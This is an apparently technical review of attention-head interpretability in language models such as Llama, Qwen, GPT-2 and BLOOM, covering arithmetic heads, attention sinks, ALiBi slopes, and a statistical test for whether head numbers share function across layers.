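Quirke also checked whether the method can detect a transfer at all. The test used a function vector, which carries information about a task shown in examples. Inserting it in Qwen raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the task was unclear from the prompt. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, inserting the same vector left the success rate at zero.

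A second check used a small transformer that Quirke trained to add and subtract digits. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact signal for the operation, and inserting that signal raised the rate of the intended answer from 4% to 94%. The best control reached 33%. The other two runs produced no strong signal of this kind, so the method couldn't be tested on them.

Both checks changed the residual stream instead of one head's output, so they don't establish that the method would detect an operation carried by a single head in a large model, particularly when the prompt specifies a different operation. In the clock example, the target prompt still contains "before", and every other head can use it. If several heads pass on the operation, replacing the output of one may not change the answer. A successful transfer would be strong evidence about what a head carries, but a failed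 one is much weaker evidence that it carries nothing specific.

### Heads that fetch the numbers in a calculation

The attention pattern of L16H21 and L15H13, the two main mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, fits the ablation results well. The explanation comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

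Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of one head at one position with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ is the original answer (158) and $r'$ the other prompt's answer (38), they measured the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right],$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The effect is large when 38 becomes more likely or 158 becomes less likely. Only a few heads had a large effect. Each of them copies information from the position of one number, or of the operator, to the final position, where the model predicts the answer.

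L16H21 tends to attend to the first number and L15H13 to the second. Bair and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues for this finding and describe it as a result about Llama 3.1 8B, but Nikankin and colleagues say they studied its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. The two heads probably do the same job in both versions, since they stand out in ablations of the newer model too.

Removing one head can ruin a calculation that happens elsewhere in the model, because the heads supply the numbers that the MLPs use to calculate the answer. Nikankin and colleagues trained classifiers to read the correct answer from the residual stream, and these succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards. In these later layers, individual MLP neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One neuron in layer 24, for instance, is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits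 of numbers in that range. When the answer is 158, many such neurons each make it slightly more likely, and together they produce it. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on these prompts.

The evidence is still incomplete. The prompts that Nikankin and colleagues swapped could differ in both numbers and in the operator, so inserting the output of a head that carries only the first number should not produce the other prompt's answer. Changing only the first number, as in the earlier example with 12 + 7 and 45 + 7, is a sharper test.

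A head may also contain several smaller mechanisms. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits attention into many narrower units and finds a group of them in Llama 3.1 8B that are active during simple arithmetic. Each fetches certain numbers according to several unrelated rules. A description of a head such as "attends to the first number" may therefore summarize many narrower functions.

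### A first-layer head that attends to the first token

The universal heads are harder to explain. Bair and colleagues examined the attention patterns of the three they found in Llama 3.1 8B and report that L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the first token, which in Llama models is a special marker (BOS) that begins every text. They suggest that L0H31 may help create the attention sink, but say a firm claim would need deeper analysis.

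This idea could explain why removing one early head damages such different tasks. Without the sink to absorb surplus attention, later heads might add irrelevant information from other tokens to the residual stream.

A broader version of the hypothesis involves massive activations, which are extremely large values in the residual stream, usually at the first token. In this version, an early head helps create the massive activation, later heads use it as their sink, and the model makes errors on many tasks when the sink disappears. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

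L0H31's attention pattern is weak evidence for the first link. At the first position, every head attends only to the first token, because there is nothing else to attend to. What L0H31 adds there therefore doesn't depend on its unusual pattern. At later positions, a first-layer head that attended only to the first token would output

$$o_i = W_O^h W_V^h x_0 \quad \text{for every position } i,$$

where $x_0$ is the vector for the BOS marker. This vector is the same in every text, so the head would add the same constant everywhere, including at the first token. It couldn't mark the first token as different from the others.

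L0H31 also puts a little of its attention elsewhere, so its output can vary slightly. But if the model mainly depends on a constant from L0H31, mean ablation should do much less damage than the zero ablation that Bair and colleagues used. The constant might still matter indirectly for the sink, for example if the first MLP works properly only when the constant is present.

### How the sink forms

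Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that MLPs create the massive activation. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can recognise the first token even without a special marker. All other tokens receive a mixture of information from several positions, but the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore larger and points in a more consistent direction. The MLPs in the first two layers detect this difference and amplify it.

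They use a simplified model to explain the difference in size. Suppose every value vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length $\alpha$ and a random part at right angles to it. If a head gives token $i$ the weight $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output is

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

At the first position, one token gets all the weight, so the sum of squared weights is 1 and the output has length 1. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the output's length then falls to about 0.65 because the random parts partly cancel out. In Llama 3.1 8B without the BOS marker, Peng and colleagues measured an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at position 64.

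They also measured the share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the BOS marker lowered this share from 93.7% to 89.4% over all layers, but barely changed it in the third layer and later (95.4% to 95.3%). The first two layers are therefore enough to rebuild the sink, and Bair and colleagues found all their universal heads in those same layers.

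That overlap is suggestive, but the mechanism doesn't depend on one special head, because at the first position every head attends only to the first token. Peng and colleagues single out one head, L0H29 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it makes the signal harder to see. Once they subtracted its output, the first token's vectors already formed a separate cluster inside the first MLP. If both groups number heads the same way, L0H29 is the head that Bair and colleagues linked to rhyming.

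*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tests the link between the massive activation and the sink. In Llama 3 8B, zeroing the first MLP's output at the BOS token prevented the massive activation, and no attention sink formed in any layer. This is strong evidence that the sink in this model depends on the massive activation. It also makes the hypothesis less likely for L1H29 and L1H31, the two universal heads that do the most damage when ablated in Llama 3.1 8B. Both heads are in the second layer, after the first MLP has made its contribution, although they could still affect later amplification.

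The sink in GPT-2 seems to have similar origins. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces it to a constant in the queries, the first MLP's processing of position information, and the structure of the key matrices. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. This account gives no special role to any single early head, including L0H10, the GPT-2 head whose removal did exceptional damage in Ryu's experiment. But L0H10 contributes to the first MLP's input, so removing it could affect the sink indirectly.

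The layer where the massive activation arises varies between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports a model in which it first appears in layer 7, with sinks in the layers that follow. If removing a first-layer head caused broad damage in such a model, the explanation would need a longer chain of causes. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) attributes the largest growth at GPT-2's first token to attention in layer 3, which increases the length of that token's vector from about 500 to 3,600. This is some evidence that heads contribute to the massive activation, but it doesn't identify a head in the first two layers that does.

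A large vector may not be the only cause of a sink, since the later heads' own weights matter too. The same work found that GPT-2 models without layer normalisation lose most of the difference in length between the first token's vector and the others, but may keep some bias towards attending to the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that later heads must separate the first token's key from other keys, and that heads with larger key vectors form stronger sinks.

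### Removing heads that attend to the sink

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found that most heads that attend strongly to the first token are not essential, even though sinks are important. They scored each head by its average attention to the BOS token, then removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing a high-scoring head generally had little effect on MMLU accuracy, while the larger drops came from removing low-scoring heads.

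They also removed many high-scoring heads together. The table gives accuracy before and after, in percent:

| Model | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K, with 12.5% of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8 → 64.1 (12.5% removed) | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6 → 69.4 (25% removed) | 71.5 → 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 → 63.1 (25% removed) | 49.1 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.9 → 64.3 (12.5% removed) | 86.1 → 31.7 |

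Scores fell only slightly on multiple-choice tests, but Qwen3 4B lost more than half of its score on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 25% of heads also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 7.7 to 20.6. These heads therefore matter more as a group than the multiple-choice results suggest.

The removable heads were mostly in deeper layers. The early layers of Llama 3.1 8B were an exception, because some heads there had high scores but removing them sometimes lowered accuracy. L0H31 may be one of these heads. The pruning results don't cover it, because Sok and colleagues never pruned the first or last layer. Their single-head scan used only MMLU, on which L0H31 matters far less than it does for writing code.

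Their findings don't contradict the hypothesis that the model relies on a sink created by early components. A deep head that attends to the first token uses the sink but may not help create it, in which case removing that head leaves the sink in place for the other heads.

### From an early head to a damaged model

Losing the sink may not damage a model as much as removing a universal head does. Peng and colleagues removed the BOS marker from the input of Mistral 7B. The share of heads giving more than 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 87.5% to 1.9%, but the loss also fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Mistral can therefore predict texts of at most 64 tokens without a sink at the first position.

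Llama may differ from Mistral. Peng and colleagues think Mistral relies less on the first token because it was trained with a sliding window, which hides the beginning of a long text from later tokens. Removing the marker from Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.79, but the sink was still there from the third layer onwards, so we can't tell from this result what would happen without the sink.

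Sok and colleagues left the first layer alone because it builds basic information about words and their positions, which all later layers use. A simpler explanation for the universal heads is that losing some of this information could damage many tasks even if the sink stayed intact.

The link between a single early head and the sink is untested. None of these experiments removes L0H31, L1H29 or L1H31 and then measures the massive activation and the later heads' attention to the first token. If both remained normal while the model's answers got much worse, the sink could not explain the damage.

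If the sink did disappear, a repair experiment could show whether its loss caused the drop in accuracy. The researcher would keep the early head switched off but restore the first token's residual stream just after the second layer to its value in the intact model. If accuracy recovered, most of the damage must have passed through the first token. If it didn't, accuracy must depend on what the head writes at other positions.

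## Does a head's number carry a function from layer to layer?

Two of the three universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B, L0H31 and L1H31, are number 31 in their layer. In most transformers, an important head's number doesn't help find similar heads in other layers, because it only indicates where the head's weights sit in memory. A few designs do link heads with the same number across layers, and a model made from another model can inherit its numbering.

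### Reordering the heads of one layer

The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head's output depends only on the layer's input and on that head's own four matrices. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the numbers 0 to $H-1$, and give each number $h$ the four matrices that used to belong to head $\pi(h)$. The layer now computes

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} o_i^{\pi(h)} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} o_i^{h}.$$

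Reordering the heads changes only the order of the terms, so the sum is the same apart from rounding. Three heads that add (1, 2), (3, −1) and (0, 4) to the residual stream add (4, 5) in any order. Later layers therefore receive the same input, and the model makes the same predictions. Each head's four matrices have to move together, because moving only the query and key matrices would combine one head's attention pattern with another head's values.

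The heads in each layer can be reordered separately. Suppose head 12 responds to commas in both layer 5 and layer 6. Swapping heads 12 and 3 in layer 6 alone doesn't change what the model computes, but the two comma heads now have different numbers. The model's computation therefore can't depend on the two heads having the same number.

Training doesn't line up head numbers across layers either. All heads in a layer normally start with weights drawn from the same random distribution and are updated by the same rule. If someone swapped two heads in layer 6 before training, the trained heads would be swapped too. Every order is therefore equally likely, and a function's head number in one layer doesn't help predict its number in the next.

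Grouped-query attention restricts the reordering but doesn't prevent it. Llama 3.1 8B has eight key-value groups of four heads in each layer. Two groups can swap places if their keys and values move with them, and the four heads within a group can be put in any order. This allows $8! \times (4!)^8$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$, orders per layer, and any head can end up with any of the 32 numbers.

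Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in *Autonomy-of-Heads* to sort the heads of each layer so that retrieval heads, which need the whole text, come first and lie next to each other in memory. The remaining heads attend only to the first 128 tokens and the most recent 256. To tell the two kinds apart, they calculate from the weights alone how many directions each head uses to match queries with keys, since retrieval heads tend to use few.

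The sorting reflects a real difference between heads. When half of the key-value groups in Llama 3.1 8B were restricted in this way, the model averaged 47.6 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 48.7 when intact and 30.9 when the restricted groups were chosen at random. The low-numbered heads in every layer of a sorted model are retrieval heads, but only because the sorting put them there.

### The same function at different numbers

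Heads in different layers can do the same job without having the same number. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied the "inhibition" heads of GPT-2 small, which stop the name-mover heads from copying the wrong name in sentences about Mary and John. The known inhibition heads are L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, so one function appears at four different numbers. L9H9 has the same number as L7H9 but does a different job, as a name mover.

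Similar attention patterns also recur from layer to layer. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, compared the patterns $A$ and $A'$ of two heads on a text of $n$ tokens with

$$S(A, A') = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left|A_{ij} - A'_{ij}\right|.$$

If one head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the similarity for that row is 0.8, compared with 1 for identical patterns.

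They write that there is "no natural alignment between heads in different layers", so they compared each head with its closest match in the other layer, chosen by average similarity over 10,000 texts. In a BERT model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the best-matched head in a layer typically had a similarity of about 0.8 to some head in the layer below, and about three quarters of the heads had a match of roughly 0.6 or better. Taking the best of 16 candidates raises these figures. But a smaller model trained on random data showed less similarity than the same model trained on Wikipedia, so learning language accounts for much of the similarity.

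### Designs that tie equal numbers together

The reordering argument fails when the design itself treats heads differently according to their number. One such design is ALiBi, a method for telling a model how far apart two tokens are. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} - m_h\,(i - j), \qquad m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

$q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors. The penalty grows with the distance $i-j$, and the slope $m_h$ depends only on the head's number, so head 12 has the same slope in every layer. Reordering the heads' weights in one layer without also reordering the slopes changes the model.

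T5 learns its position biases instead. Each head has a bias for each range of distances, and head 12 uses the same biases in every layer. RealFormer, a 2020 variant of the transformer, adds head 12's attention scores from one layer to head 12's scores in the next, before the softmax, so the higher head builds on the lower head's scores.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues' Reuse Transformer goes further by having some heads copy their attention weights from the layer below. When a layer reuses all its heads, each one copies the head with the same number. When it reuses only some, each copies a head with a different number. For example, if 6 of 12 heads are reused, heads 6 to 11 copy heads 0 to 5. Either way, each head has its own value and output matrices, so two heads with the same attention pattern can move different information.

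ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, uses one set of weights for all its layers, so heads with the same number have identical weights in every layer. Looped models run a block of layers several times, so head 12 in the block's third layer has the same weights on every pass, but head 12 in the fourth layer has its own, unrelated weights. Heads with identical weights can still behave differently, because the residual stream changes between passes.

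In T5, RealFormer and ALBERT, reordering the heads still leaves the output unchanged if every layer gets the same new order and T5's biases move with their heads. The number 12 is arbitrary in these models, but heads numbered 12 in different layers share something.

GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen have none of these links. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream before the first layer. The others use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position but are the same for every head.

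### First-token attention in BLOOM

The clearest report of a behaviour that clusters by number concerns BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models that use ALiBi. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, measured how much attention each head gives the first token and called a head collapsed if the average was above 50%. In all four models, collapsed heads were concentrated at the same numbers across many layers:

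| Model | Heads per layer | Numbers where collapse is common | Share of heads affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | 16 | 9 to 15 | 44% |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 16 | 9 to 15 | 36% |
| BLOOM-3b | 32 | 20 to 30 | 38% |
| BLOOM-7b1 | 32 | 21 to 30 | 31% |

Chance can't explain why unhealthy heads cluster at certain head numbers. In BLOOM-1b7, 142 of the 384 heads were collapsed or otherwise unhealthy by Schallon's criteria. If these were spread evenly over the 16 head numbers, about 62 would be at numbers 9 to 15. Schallon selected 108 collapsed heads for repair at those numbers in layers 5 to 22 alone.

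The count depends on the threshold. Schallon describes two clear clusters of heads, one giving the first token almost no attention and one giving it more than 80%. But the heads at number 5 mostly lie in between, with values from 0.17 to 0.67 in layers 5 to 22, so a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6 would classify some of them differently.

Schallon's explanation is that the higher numbers have the steepest distance penalty, so their heads can't afford to attend to distant tokens and settle on the first one. The paper's own formula gives the opposite order. These are its slopes and penalties for 16 heads, with a last column calculated from them:

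| Head | Slope | Penalty at distance 10 | Penalty at distance 100 | Factor on the attention weight at distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7071 | 7.07 | 70.71 | $2 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 4 | 0.1768 | 1.77 | 17.68 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 8 | 0.0442 | 0.44 | 4.42 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.0110 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The factor compares a token 100 positions back with the current token when their scores are otherwise equal. Head 15 has the weakest penalty.

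The first token gets the largest penalty because it is the most distant, though Schallon assumes it is exempt. The mistake may come from how many programs calculate the penalty. They add $m_h j$ instead of subtracting $m_h(i-j)$. The two differ by $m_h i$, which is the same for every token $j$, so the softmax gives the same weights. The added term is zero for the first token but positive for every later one.

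The reverse of Schallon's explanation is more plausible. A head can use the first token as an attention sink only if its distance penalty lets it attend that far back. From 100 tokens away, head 0 would have to score the first token more than 70 units higher than the current one to offset the penalty, while head 15 needs a difference of less than half a unit. Heads with steep penalties therefore have to put their surplus attention on nearby tokens.

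The larger models fit this account. With 32 heads, the slopes fall half as fast from one number to the next, and the affected range starts at number 20 or 21 instead of 9. But the slope at the start of the range is similar, at 0.031 in the 16-head models and 0.026 or 0.022 in the 32-head ones. Head 31 is an exception, because it has the weakest penalty of all but lies outside the affected range in both 32-head models.

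A weak penalty doesn't force a head to collapse. Schallon gave the 108 heads new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero and trained only those heads. All 108 stopped concentrating on the first token within three epochs, although their slopes hadn't changed. Fifteen epochs of further training without new starting weights fixed none of them. The repair raised perplexity on 12 test prompts from 21.5 to 27.5, which Schallon attributes to the specialised training text.

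A researcher could test the slopes directly by training a small model with the slopes in reverse order. If the collapsed heads then appeared at the low numbers, the slopes would be responsible. Even so, BLOOM shows only that heads with the same number in different layers can share a tendency to attend to the first token, not that they do the same job on any task.

### The claim of a shared slice

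Schallon also reports that a disturbance spreads between heads with the same number in different layers. After the repair, Schallon continued training on C4, a collection of web text, and tracked some healthy heads whose weights stayed fixed. Their attention to the first token still drifted, because the repaired heads had changed the residual stream. For heads numbered 15, the average drift rose from 0.083 after three epochs to 0.154 after fifteen. Schallon attributes this to the fact that heads with the same number "read the same dimensional slice of the QKV projection".

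Each layer has its own projection matrix, which turns the residual stream into queries, keys and values. The rows for head 15 are in the same place in every layer's matrix, but they contain different weights. Each row has a weight for every entry of the residual stream, so every head reads the whole stream. The head's output matrix can also write to every entry. A change in L10H15's output therefore reaches all 16 heads of layer 11, and how strongly each one responds depends on its learned weights.

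Similarly, swapping heads 15 and 2 in layer 11, together with their slopes, moves their rows within the matrix but doesn't change what the model computes.

The measurements are also too few to establish a pattern:

| Number | Fixed heads | Drift after 3 epochs | Drift after 15 epochs | Schallon's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 0.083 | 0.154 | Spreading |
| 13 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.070 | Spreading |
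| 9 | 4 | 0.034 | 0.051 | Stable |
| 10 | 3 | 0.046 | 0.046 | Stable |
| 12 | 3 | 0.007 | 0.019 | Stable |

Drift grew by about half at both number 13 and number 9, yet Schallon calls one spreading and the other stable. At number 12, drift nearly tripled from a very low level. If number 15 really is more sensitive, the shared slope could explain it. A weak penalty leaves all four heads exposed to changes in distant tokens, so they could drift together without passing anything to one another.

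Where researchers have traced a signal from one head to another, the two heads usually have different numbers. In GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues found that L3H0, which detects repeated tokens, sends a signal to L7H9, and that L8H6 and L8H10 send signals to L9H9. They split the product of each head's value and output matrices into 64 components that each write in a single direction. One component of L8H6 matched what L9H9 reads far better than the others did, scoring five standard deviations above the average.

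Removing the best-matched component from an inhibition head usually weakened L9H9's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%, so these directions carry a signal the model uses. L7H9 has the same number as L9H9, but it is only one of four inhibition heads that send L9H9 a similar signal. GPT-2 doesn't use ALiBi, but a shared slice would exist in any transformer that stores its heads in order.

### Matching heads by function

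Yang and colleagues needed to pair heads in different layers to reduce the time a model spends scoring every earlier token, which is much of its running time on long texts. They propose dividing the layers into blocks and doing the full scoring only in the first layer of each block. The retrieval heads in that layer save the positions of the highest-scoring tokens. Retrieval heads in the rest of the block attend only to saved positions, using their own keys and values, so each must be paired with a head in the first layer whose positions it will use.

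The simplest rule would be to borrow from the head with the same number. Yang and colleagues reject it because it assumes that equal numbers have the same function in adjacent layers, an assumption they call unreliable. They compare what the heads look for instead. Apart from scaling and position, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_j \cdot M_h x_i$, with

$$M_h = (W_K^h)^\top W_Q^h.$$

They measure the similarity of head $h$ in one layer and head $h'$ in another by

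$$\frac{\langle M_h, M_{h'} \rangle}{\|M_h\|\,\|M_{h'}\|},$$

where $\langle M_h, M_{h'} \rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. The result is 1 when the matrices are equal up to a positive factor and 0 when they have nothing in common. Each later head borrows from the most similar retrieval head in the first layer. In models with grouped-query attention, whole groups borrow from whole groups, and the similarity of two groups is the average over their pairs of heads.

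This uses only the weights, so it needs no text or training, and the order of the heads can't affect it. But it ignores the rotary encoding, which also influences where a head attends. Yang and colleagues found that the encoding hardly changes which heads count as retrieval heads, but that doesn't show whether it changes which heads match.

They give no result for borrowing from the head with the same number, or from a random head, so the benefit of matching is unknown. They also tested a version that borrowed keys and values as well as positions. Its accuracy collapsed, so even well-matched heads in neighbouring layers evidently store information in different forms.

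### How often numbers repeat by chance

A list of important heads will often contain the same number more than once. Suppose a study finds ten heads in ten different layers, with 32 heads per layer. If the numbers are random, the probability that all ten differ is

$$\frac{32 \times 31 \times \dots \times 23}{32^{10}} \approx 0.21,$$

so at least one number repeats with a probability of 0.79. This is the birthday problem, in which a fairly small group of people probably includes two with the same birthday. The ten heads form 45 pairs, each with a 1 in 32 chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is 1.4.

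If we choose the number 12 in advance, the probability that two or more of the ten heads have that number is only about 4%. Someone who notices a repeated 12 in a finished list should instead use the first figure, the probability that any number repeats, because a repeated 5 or 27 would have looked just as interesting.

### Universal heads and inherited numbers

The universal heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* repeat numbers more neatly than this calculation would lead one to expect:

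| Model | Heads per layer | Heads per key-value group | Universal heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4 | L0H31, L1H29, L1H31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 3 | L0H22, L0H23, L1H23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 4 | L0H29, L0H31, L1H29, L1H31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 7 | L0H3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40 | 5 | L0H27 |

Bair and colleagues remark that these heads are typically among the last in their layer, which is true of the Llama models but not of either Qwen model.

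In the 1B model, heads 29 and 31 are the universal heads in both layers. If every pair of the 32 heads in a layer were equally likely to be universal, the two layers would match by chance 1 time in 496. But heads 28 to 31 form one key-value group, and two heads that share keys and values may well matter together. Given that each layer's pair lies within one group, the chance of the same group is 1 in 8 and the chance of the same two positions within it is 1 in 6, so the chance of a match is 1 in 48. In the 8B model, the only universal head in the first layer has the same number as one of the two in the second, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16.

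The agreement between the three Llama models adds almost nothing to this, because they are related and probably count as one observation. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, it said it had made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the result further. The 1B model still has 32 heads in eight groups, so its heads could have kept their old numbers. The 3B model has three heads per group instead of four. If pruning removed one head from each group and left the rest in order, the last head of the layer would remain last, but its number would change from 31 to 23. Consistent with this, head 23 is universal in the 3B model's first two layers.

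That leaves one match in the 8B model, which would occur by chance 1 time in 16. The evidence looks somewhat stronger if L0H29, the rhyming head, also counts, because the first two layers then have the same pair of head numbers. But nobody predicted these numbers in advance, and the Qwen models can't be used to check the pattern because each has only one universal head.

The damage from ablating these heads is also evidence against a shared function. In the 8B model, ablating L1H31 hurts mathematics about as much as ablating L1H29, and far more than ablating L0H31, the head with the same number in the layer below.

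The other reported match is between two models. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra notes that the most important head is at the same position in both distilled models, but doesn't name the position. Both models have 28 layers, with 12 heads per layer in the 1.5B model and 28 in the 7B model. If the top head could be anywhere, the chance of both layer and head number matching would be 1 in 784. If the function belongs in one particular layer, only the head number is left to chance, and the chance of a match is 1 in 28.

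Distillation can't have transferred the head's position from DeepSeek-R1, because that model's text contains no information about which head did what. However, both models started from Qwen2.5 models, and further training leaves heads where they are. The question is therefore whether the match already existed between the two Qwen2.5 models and, if so, whether one of them inherited weights from the other. Their residual streams have different widths, so the matrices $M_h$ can't be compared directly. A researcher could instead give both models the same text and compare the two heads' attention patterns. A match between models would not be evidence that heads with the same number in different layers of one model share a function.

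Matching head numbers are more useful as a sign that one model descends from another. The mathematics heads L16H21 and L15H13 stand out in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Even if such heads always appeared in layers 15 and 16, two separately trained models would match on both head numbers only 1 time in 1,024, so the newer model probably inherited these heads.

### Testing a model against random reorderings

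The reordering argument also provides a test for a whole model. Choose a measure of similarity $s$ between heads in different layers, calculate it for every pair of heads in adjacent layers, and average it over the pairs with equal numbers:

$$T = \frac{1}{(L-1)H} \sum_{l=0}^{L-2} \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} s\big((l,h),\,(l+1,h)\big)$$

The next step is to shuffle the numbers within each layer, independently of the other layers, and calculate $T$ again. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of all 10,001 values of $T$, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. The shuffles take little time because they change only which similarities enter the average.

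For two layers of three heads, the similarities might be:

| | Head 0, next layer | Head 1, next layer | Head 2, next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The equal-number pairs average 0.53, above the overall average of 0.46. Of the six ways to pair the heads one to one, only one does better, with an average of 0.80. It pairs head 0 with head 1, head 1 with head 0 and head 2 with head 2. Two of the six pairings therefore score at least 0.53, which gives a p-value of 2/6, or 0.33. Each head has a close counterpart in the next layer, but we can't tell which one from the head's number.

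With grouped-query attention, the shuffles should move groups as whole units and reorder heads only within their group. Otherwise, a similarity between groups could be mistaken for a similarity between individual heads.

The measure $s$ should fit the claim. For a claim about where heads attend, researchers can measure how much their attention patterns overlap. However, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which makes almost any two of them look similar. Leaving out that token and rescaling the remaining weights avoids this problem, but it doesn't suit BLOOM, where attention to the first token is the behaviour being studied. For a claim about function, researchers can compare how much removing each head harms performance on a range of tasks, which takes a full scan for each task.

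The shared-slice claim needs a measure of communication. Wang's map of connections uses

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

where $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the residual stream and $R$ the matrix through which the later head reads from it. If the two were oriented at random, $C^2$ would average 1 divided by the width of the stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. If equal numbers shared a channel, their $C$ would be higher than that of other pairs the same number of layers apart.

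The test should first be tried on models where a link is known to exist. In BLOOM, heads with the same number in different layers should be more alike in their attention to the first token than they are after the head numbers are shuffled. The same should hold for retrieval heads in a model whose heads Yang and colleagues have sorted. GPT-2 and Pythia should show no more similarity than expected by chance. If either does, the next step would be to find out whether someone sorted its heads or made it from another model.
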